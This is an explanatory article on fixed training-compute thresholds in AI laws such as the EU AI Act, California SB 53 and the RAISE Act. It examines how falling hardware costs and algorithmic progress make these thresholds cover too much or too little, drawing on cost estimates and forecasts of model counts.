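# Fixed training-compute thresholds in AI regulation: how they come to cover too much and too little

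## What is a compute threshold, and what is it meant to catch?

A compute threshold is a legal rule that selects AI models for scrutiny by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. These thresholds stay fixed as the technology changes. They can come to cover too much because hardware gets cheaper, so smaller developers can afford training runs that exceed them, even when the resulting models are ordinary by the standards of the day. They can also come to cover too little because training methods improve, so a developer can reach a dangerous capability with fewer operations and stay well below the threshold.

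### Counting operations

The laws measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, in the number format that computers use for decimals. The American texts also count whole-number operations. The count is a total over the whole of training, and is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

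An Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs at most 312 trillion operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the EU's threshold in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips, and reaching California's would take about 530,000.

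Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 total operations (Federal Register, 2023). It separately covered any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

A developer can estimate the total without metering any chips. For a standard large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

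C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments that the model processes during training). A token that the model processes twice counts twice. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

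Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number used per token.

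Providers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. In the Commission's example, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the 405-billion-parameter example would need about 21 million chip-hours. Providers may use either method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. An error of that size matters only for models close to the threshold, because training runs differ in compute by factors of ten or more.

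### The lines in law

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program doesn't qualify, however much compute its training took. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

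A provider can contest the presumption, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It must prove that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, since in its view a model that needs them still poses the risk.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies training models above the threshold to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. A newer federal order sets up a voluntary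 scheme for frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. It contains no compute figure and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to define which models count, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

States have kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training exceeded it. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

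New York amended its RAISE Act to nearly match California's law. The act originally used compute to decide which developers were large, but the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of a frontier model and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315, has the same compute threshold, revenue test and 72-hour deadline, and also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers.

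South Korea also uses a threshold of 10^26, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), which takes the figure from the government's notice on the decree that accompanies the act. Operators of a system above the threshold may have to plan for risks and protect users throughout the system's life. The act and decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* page.

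| Rule | Line (total training operations) | Status in December 2026 | Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25; rebuttable presumption of systemic risk | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Revoked 20 January 2025 | The clause that sets the line is silent |
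| California SB 53 | More than 10^26; extra duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 | Yes, by name |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes, by name |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Large developers file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, by name |
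| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | In force since 22 January 2026 | The notice refers to cumulative compute |

### Which operations count

Two laws with the same compute threshold can still differ in which stages of training they count. In pre-training, which has usually taken most of the compute, the model learns from a very large body of data. Fine-tuning then adjusts it on smaller, chosen datasets, and reinforcement learning adjusts it by rewarding good answers. The three state laws count the compute used in all these stages, plus any used for other "material modifications" by the developer.

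As a general rule, the European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model, even if the developer discards some of that data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to test the finished model does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments that only taught the researchers something.

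In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model. The Commission says that the developer need not count the compute used to train the parent towards the new model's total. A distilled model can therefore get much of its ability from a very large training run even though its reported compute is small.

In a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler propose counting only pre-training compute. They write that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep updating the count. But they also report that improvements after pre-training can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, a large gain in capability may barely change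 the compute count, whether or not a law includes fine-tuning. The argument that fine-tuning adds too little compute to matter also weakens as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

These rules mostly don't apply to companies that adapt someone else's model. In the EU, a company that fine-tunes another's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". A small firm that lightly adapts a giant model probably falls outside it, although the wording is not entirely clear.

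### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators worry about dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or automating hacking. Nobody can test a model for these before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use because it has to reserve the chips and money in advance. The AI Act relies on this advance knowledge. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, and if the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then rather than at release.

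The number is also easy to calculate from the formula, and outsiders can check it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the total without learning how the customer designed the model. Heim and Koessler add that compute rises with cost, which was meant to exclude small developers. California law includes similar considerations. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether others can verify the result.

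Heim and Koessler defend compute only as an "initial filter", an early test that takes little effort to apply and picks out models for closer examination, but does not show that they are dangerous. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on that closer examination, which can include tests of what the model can do. There are real arguments on both sides about how well compute works even as a first filter.

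### Two ways to be wrong

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers models or developers that do not pose the risk it targets, and under-inclusive when it misses models or developers that do.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** (above the line) | The rule works as intended | Over-inclusive: scrutiny without a reason |
| **Not covered** (below the line) | Under-inclusive: a dangerous model escapes | The rule works as intended |

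Filling in this table requires a definition of "dangerous", and the laws differ on it. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the 10^25 line is meant to capture the most advanced models. The Commission's later guidelines add that this is not a fixed level of capability and will move as models improve. Danger in this sense is relative, because it depends on how close a model is to the current frontier. California instead defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This standard is absolute, so a model remains dangerous even after a competitor releases something better. A model that led the field two years ago might therefore no longer count as dangerous on the EU's reading but still count as dangerous on California's.

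California's legislators anticipated that a threshold could cover too much or too little. In the findings that open SB 53, they say they want to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also concede that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

At any given time, lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also covers more harmless ones. In 2026, Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Whether those later models belong in the upper left or the upper right of the table depends on what they can do, which can't be determined from the number of operations.

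The laws also differ in whether a misclassified model can be reclassified. In the EU, a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue for an exemption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. SB 53 allows neither. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model in California, whatever it can do. The act encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving such a model but does not require them to, and a company that has never trained a larger model has no duties as a frontier developer.

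## How fast does cheaper hardware bring smaller developers over the line?

The cost of reaching a compute threshold is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each one. The law fixes the number of operations, so the cost falls as better chips lower the price of each one.

### What a run at the threshold costs

Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second. That is roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used since 2023, when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a well-organised training run might achieve 40% of the peak. In an hour, one chip then performs:

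10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations

At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours, which is 2,900 chips running for 100 days. The run costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about $7 million at $1. Reaching California's threshold costs ten times as much, about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour or $69 million at $1.

These figures cover only the final run, not salaries, data, earlier experiments or failed attempts. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark multiplied a similar estimate by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster faults, and got about $10 million for the EU's threshold and $104 million for the American one. The research group Epoch AI, in *Data on AI Models*, estimated that a model at the EU's threshold would cost tens of millions of dollars on 2025 hardware.

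### How fast operations get cheaper

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. At 49% a year, a dollar buys twice as much computing every 1.7 years.

Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A trend based on twelve quarters and one big change of chip generation could easily be off, but a longer comparison also gives growth of about 49% a year. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016.

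Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed an improvement of 1.3 times a year, and cited earlier work that found 1.4. At 1.3 times a year, the price of an operation takes almost nine years to fall tenfold, compared with just under six at 49% a year. After a tenfold fall, a run at California's threshold would cost what a run at the EU's threshold costs now.

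The table below applies Epoch AI's range to developers with a fixed budget. It starts from $2 per H100-hour and assumes that the price developers pay for compute falls as fast as hardware price-performance improves.

| Budget for the final run | Threshold | Years to reach it at 36% a year | At 49% | At 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10^25 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $5 million | 10^25 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
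| $1 million | 10^25 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| $10 million | 10^26 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Better chips alone would bring a company with $5 million to spend past the EU's threshold in two or three years, and past California's about six years after that.

### Shorter numbers make the threshold cheaper still

Developers can also lower the cost of each operation by using shorter numbers, because a chip can multiply two 8-bit numbers faster than two 16-bit numbers, at some loss of precision. An H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, according to the specifications in Epoch AI's forecast.

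The laws count 16-bit and 8-bit operations alike. California's definition, as summarised in *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), doesn't mention precision. Training a model of a given size on a given amount of data takes the same number of operations at either precision, but a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can do it in about half the chip-hours. The cost of reaching the EU's threshold therefore falls from $14 million to $7 million on the same chips. Clark assumed 8-bit training, which is why his starting figure, before the allowance for failures, was $6.9 million.

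Epoch AI's 49% does not include this saving, because its measure multiplies each operation by the length of the numbers involved. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts performance at 32 bits, and notes that training usually runs at lower precision and so may be faster than the chart suggests. At Epoch AI's rate, halving the length of the numbers saves as much as about 1.7 years of ordinary hardware progress. Developers can only do this a few times, though. Going from 8 bits to 4 might halve the cost again on chips built for it, but the numbers can't get much shorter than that.

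### Rental prices went up in 2026

The estimates so far use purchase prices, but smaller developers often rent their chips. Rental prices depend on demand as well as on how good the chips are.

H100 rental prices fell for most of 2025. Amazon's cloud business cut its price by about 44% in June, according to IntuitionLabs, and by the end of the year some smaller cloud companies were charging between $1.49 and $2.99 an hour. The price of one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose almost 40% to $2.35 by March 2026. These contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which uses a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

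H100 prices did not drop as Blackwell chips arrived, although most people in the market had expected them to because the new chips do the same work more cheaply. Companies needed far more computing to run models for their users, especially AI agents that work through long tasks. Memory prices also rose sharply, which made new servers more expensive and led some cloud companies to delay or abandon purchases. SemiAnalysis found that customers were renewing some H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

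Prices were higher still in the autumn. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour to rent according to an index of actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour. That is about three and a half times the H100's transaction price in October, but the B200 is less than three and a half times as fast at the same precision.

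| H100 price | Date | Per hour | Cost of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 | $1.70 | $11.8 million |
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | March 2026 | $2.35 | $16.3 million |
| Transaction index (EconoTimes) | October 2026 | $2.74 | $19.0 million |
| Median advertised price (EconoTimes) | October 2026 | $3.53 | $24.5 million |

The last column uses the same 6.9 million chip-hours as before. Between late 2025 and late 2026, the EU's threshold became more expensive to reach for a company renting H100s. The direction of the change is clear, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain because the rows come from different indices.

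*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) shows a similar split in advertised prices. The median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer changed over that period, which may explain part of the rise. The cheaper chips are also slower, so a low price per hour doesn't necessarily mean a low price per operation.

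This suggests that the table of budgets above is optimistic, at least in the short run. Chip buyers got much more computing power per dollar in 2025, but the companies that own the chips have not had to pass the gain on to renters.

### What a glut would do

Rental prices could also fall suddenly. If investors lost faith in AI and developers cancelled their plans, cloud companies would have large numbers of idle chips. They would have reason to accept any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep, even if it never repaid the purchase price. At 50 cents an hour per chip, a training run at the EU's threshold on H100s would cost about $3.5 million.

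Unlike gradual improvement in chips, a fall like this could happen within months, far faster than a legislature can amend a threshold. It could also reverse, as the recovery from the October 2025 low illustrates, while the gains from better chips last.

A drop in AI investment would have mixed effects on the number of models above the threshold. Small developers could afford larger training runs if chips became cheaper, but the largest developers would probably spend less. In Epoch AI's "conservative" scenario, investment levels off and the most expensive computing cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion, compared with $200 billion in its median scenario. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 is 61, compared with 235 in the median scenario. But Epoch AI did not model how a drop in investment would affect chip prices, so the estimate of 61 leaves out small developers who would cross the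 threshold because chips became cheaper.

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis thought prices were more likely to keep rising than to fall. It also listed developments that might change that, including the many new Blackwell clusters due to start up during the year.

### Forecasts of how many models will cross

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, the interval is 45 to 148, with a median of 81.

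Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power the world will use for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and 6.3, from the record of 2017 to 2023. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other, a choice they describe as subjective. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.

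Next they divided the training compute among models. They assumed that the largest model of each year uses between 5% and 50% of it, and that the rest follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Each factor of ten below that got about a tenth as much as the one above it. Finally, they generated models at random until they had used up the compute at each scale, counted how many were above each threshold, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

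| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32–64 (median 45) | 3–11 (median 7) | 10 |
| 2026 | 51–119 (median 77) | 12–38 (median 24) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 76–201 (median 117) | 27–81 (median 47) | 80 |
| 2028 | 103–306 (median 165) | 45–148 (median 81) | – |

When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell inside its 90% intervals, but this was a limited test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The method also estimated that there were 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24.

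These numbers are not forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. For example, the EU does not regulate a model that a company releases only in China, but its rules can cover heavily modified versions of existing models, which Kumar and Manning did not count.

### Models and developers counted so far

In the most recent public list of models above the EU's threshold, from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. The count of 33 fits Kumar and Manning's forecast, which rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later. The number has almost certainly grown a lot since. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

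The 33 models came from only 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, so these three companies account for more than half. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu made two each, while ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and Saudi Aramco made one each.

Three of the twelve, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, were well-funded start-ups but modest in size compared with the rest. Their six models make up less than a fifth of the list, and Epoch AI estimates that four are within about 20% of the threshold. Its own calculation for Inflection-2.5 came out slightly below 10^25. Epoch AI listed the model anyway because it outperformed its predecessor, for which Inflection had reported 10^25. Clark had predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, and guessed that Mistral would be one of them. Clark seems to have been right about Mistral, but as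 of mid-2025 few other small companies had joined it on the list.

Far fewer models are above 10^26. Epoch AI lists only two: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate it labels "speculative". Neither developer is small, and the cluster that trained Grok-3 cost about $4 billion.

Outsiders have to estimate many of these totals because developers keep them secret. Where a company gives too little information, Epoch AI works backwards from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates may be too high for newer models, which need less compute to get the same score. Epoch AI considers the "confident" figures in its wider database accurate to within a factor of three and the "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30.

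On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that these include some of the models that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN pointed out that the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training. One reply noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the 10^26 threshold.

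If other developers are similar, the forecasts for 10^26 are too high. Both put the number between 24 and 30 by the end of 2026, while Crowell & Moring, writing that year, counted only a handful. No public list is recent enough to check the forecasts against.

### Bigger budgets have mattered more than cheaper chips

Cheaper hardware is only one reason more models cross a fixed threshold. Developers also spend more on each run and train for longer, and new competitors enter the field.

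Epoch AI's forecast breaks down the growth in compute used for the largest training run, which has risen by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Spending on hardware grew by a factor of about 3 a year, price-performance by 1.3, and the length of the run by about 1.13. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are proportional to their logarithms. Spending accounts for roughly three-quarters and cheaper hardware for less than a fifth. Using the newer estimate of 49% a year for price-performance raises the hardware share to about a quarter.

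*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models the way aviation regulators certify aircraft, cites similar figures on spending. In the research it cites, investment in frontier training doubled every nine months, so it grew about 2.5-fold a year. The most expensive training run cost $600,000 in 2017 and over $100 million by 2024. The proposal assumed that regulators would have few models to deal with because dangerous ones cost so much to train.

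Dean's forecast, which Kumar and Manning used, gives hardware a larger role. It splits the 3.4-fold yearly growth in computing for AI into factors of 1.35 from more chips, 1.65 from better chips and 1.5 from using a larger share of the chips for AI. Under this split, better chips are the largest contributor, at about 40% of the growth. But each better chip costs more, so this overstates how much cheaper an operation has become.

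New entrants seem to contribute least to the growing number of models above a fixed threshold. According to Epoch AI, the number of models close to the largest training run has grown by about 11% a year since 2010. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold tied to the largest run would cover a fairly steady number of models each year. Most of the increase comes from established developers training ever larger models.

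Epoch AI also reports that hardware efficiency is "unimportant" to its predictions. It tested this by varying each input between a low and a high value and measuring how much the count of models above 10^26 changed. Hardware efficiency made little difference because its future is fairly predictable, while investment in 2030 could vary by a factor of 300. The test therefore gives little indication of how much cheaper hardware contributes to the growth.

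Hardware matters much more for small developers, because a company whose budget stays at $5 million can reach the threshold only if operations get cheaper. The forecasts are also least reliable for these companies, because both rely on a database of notable models that covers the frontier well but misses many smaller models. Epoch AI found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. It warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for models a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the largest. By 2028, many models just above the EU's threshold will probably be in that range.

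The history of training runs above 10^23 operations may be a better guide. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts two models above that level in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, and attributes the growth to both rising investment and cheaper hardware. A run of that size now costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which many university groups can afford. If hardware price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, and rental prices eventually follow, a run at the EU's threshold will cost the same amount in about eleven and a half years.

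## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation, while better training methods lower the number of operations a developer needs for a given result. Once that number drops below a legal threshold, a developer can build a model with the same capability and danger that the law no longer covers.

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the term for better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms, because all of these let a model reach the same capability with less computation.

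### How researchers measure the saving

The basic measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which compares the operations that an old and a new method need for the same result:

compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much training compute was saved by the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The best English-to-French translation model of an older design in 2017 took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train. A basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of about 23-fold.

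For language models, the result is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the relationship as a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage.

Researchers can measure a gain by experiment, training a model with and without a new technique and comparing how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. They can also estimate it from history, by collecting many past models and fitting a curve that predicts loss from both compute and date. A simple version of that curve is:

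loss = A × (C × g^t)^(−k)

Here C is the training compute, t is the number of years since some starting date, g is the yearly gain, and A and k are constants. For the loss to stay the same as t grows, C × g^t has to stay the same, so the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. If g is 3, a result that takes 9 × 10^25 operations today takes 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. Researchers call C × g^t effective compute.

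The same method works with benchmark scores in place of loss. Scores are closer to what legislators care about, but they are noisier, and developers can train models to do well on particular tests.

### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, from around 200 papers and 25 evaluations they ran themselves. All the results were on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank.

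Their curve treats model size and data separately. It starts from a known scaling law, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the date, so that a newer model behaves as if it were larger and trained on more data. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the reduction in parameters needed is multiplied by the reduction in data needed. They compared about 90 versions of this curve by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

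The preferred model in *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the time it took for the compute needed for a given loss to halve at 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3). This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. A later version of the paper keeps the central estimate of about eight months but gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

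The interval is wide partly because developers adopted better methods while also buying more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The curve also combines gains from better data with gains from better use of the same data. This matters little for a compute threshold, since both reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability.

The central rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times over nine years. Ho and colleagues warn against taking this number literally. They never observed a gain that large between two actual models and found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. Some improvements may work only at the scale for which researchers developed them.

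### Much of the gain appears only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the improvements behind it. They trained small transformers and removed or replaced one improvement at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, an older design, but the improvements overlapped and together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

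The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while a transformer processes all the tokens together. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

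The compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on how much compute the developer is using, so Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function of compute, f(C). They estimate that two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. One is the move from LSTMs to transformers. The other is the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data.

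A fixed threshold holds compute constant, so gains that come only from moving to larger scales should not count towards the rate at which capabilities become achievable below it. Suppose nobody invents anything after the transformer, but developers keep buying more compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing, so a historical fit that uses the LSTM as its baseline shows continued algorithmic progress, even though there is none relative to an earlier transformer.

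The evidence for this explanation is also limited. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than many current models, and the results depend on extrapolating its curve across many powers of ten. The reconstruction also reaches a total gain of only 3,360-fold. It leaves out better training data because Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates of its effect too uncertain.

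Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured that missing part. They took a publicly documented model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two savings multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year.

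### What smaller developers gain

Sanderson and colleagues divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which save about the same proportion of compute at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little, or even hurt, until the model is large. They tested examples of both on small copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones.

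*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a plainer account by one of the researchers, estimates that compute-dependent innovations produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far. A typical example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. It made little difference when researchers introduced it in 2019, because their models were small enough to fit in memory without it. It became valuable once models grew too large for the chips' memory.

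The largest copy of GPT-2 in these tests had about 165 million parameters, and the team measured its loss rather than its capabilities. One of the three techniques behind the 3.5-fold gain, FlashAttention, mainly saves time by moving less data between a chip's processors and its memory. It hardly changes the number of operations, which is what the legal thresholds count, so the saving under those thresholds may be smaller.

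Scale-dependent gains help small developers less, because teams that can afford only small runs don't reach the scale at which the gains appear. But the runs tested by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han were very small, mostly between 10^16 and 10^19 operations, which is a million to a billion times below the EU's threshold. Sanderson and colleagues place the main benefits of mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the model, above about 10^23 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, which is above that level.

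A company with a few million dollars can therefore use many of the techniques that large laboratories use while staying below both thresholds. Scale dependence makes a student with one rented machine much less likely to match a frontier model, but it offers little reassurance about runs of 10^24 operations or more.

Some gains may even be larger for small models. Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection helps small models most, because they have little room for useless material, while a large model can absorb almost everything. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. According to a summary of *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a note by the research organisation METR, contestants made training 31 times faster between May 2024 and March 2026. That is about 6.5 times a year, although part of the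 gain comes from making the chips work faster rather than from needing fewer operations.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

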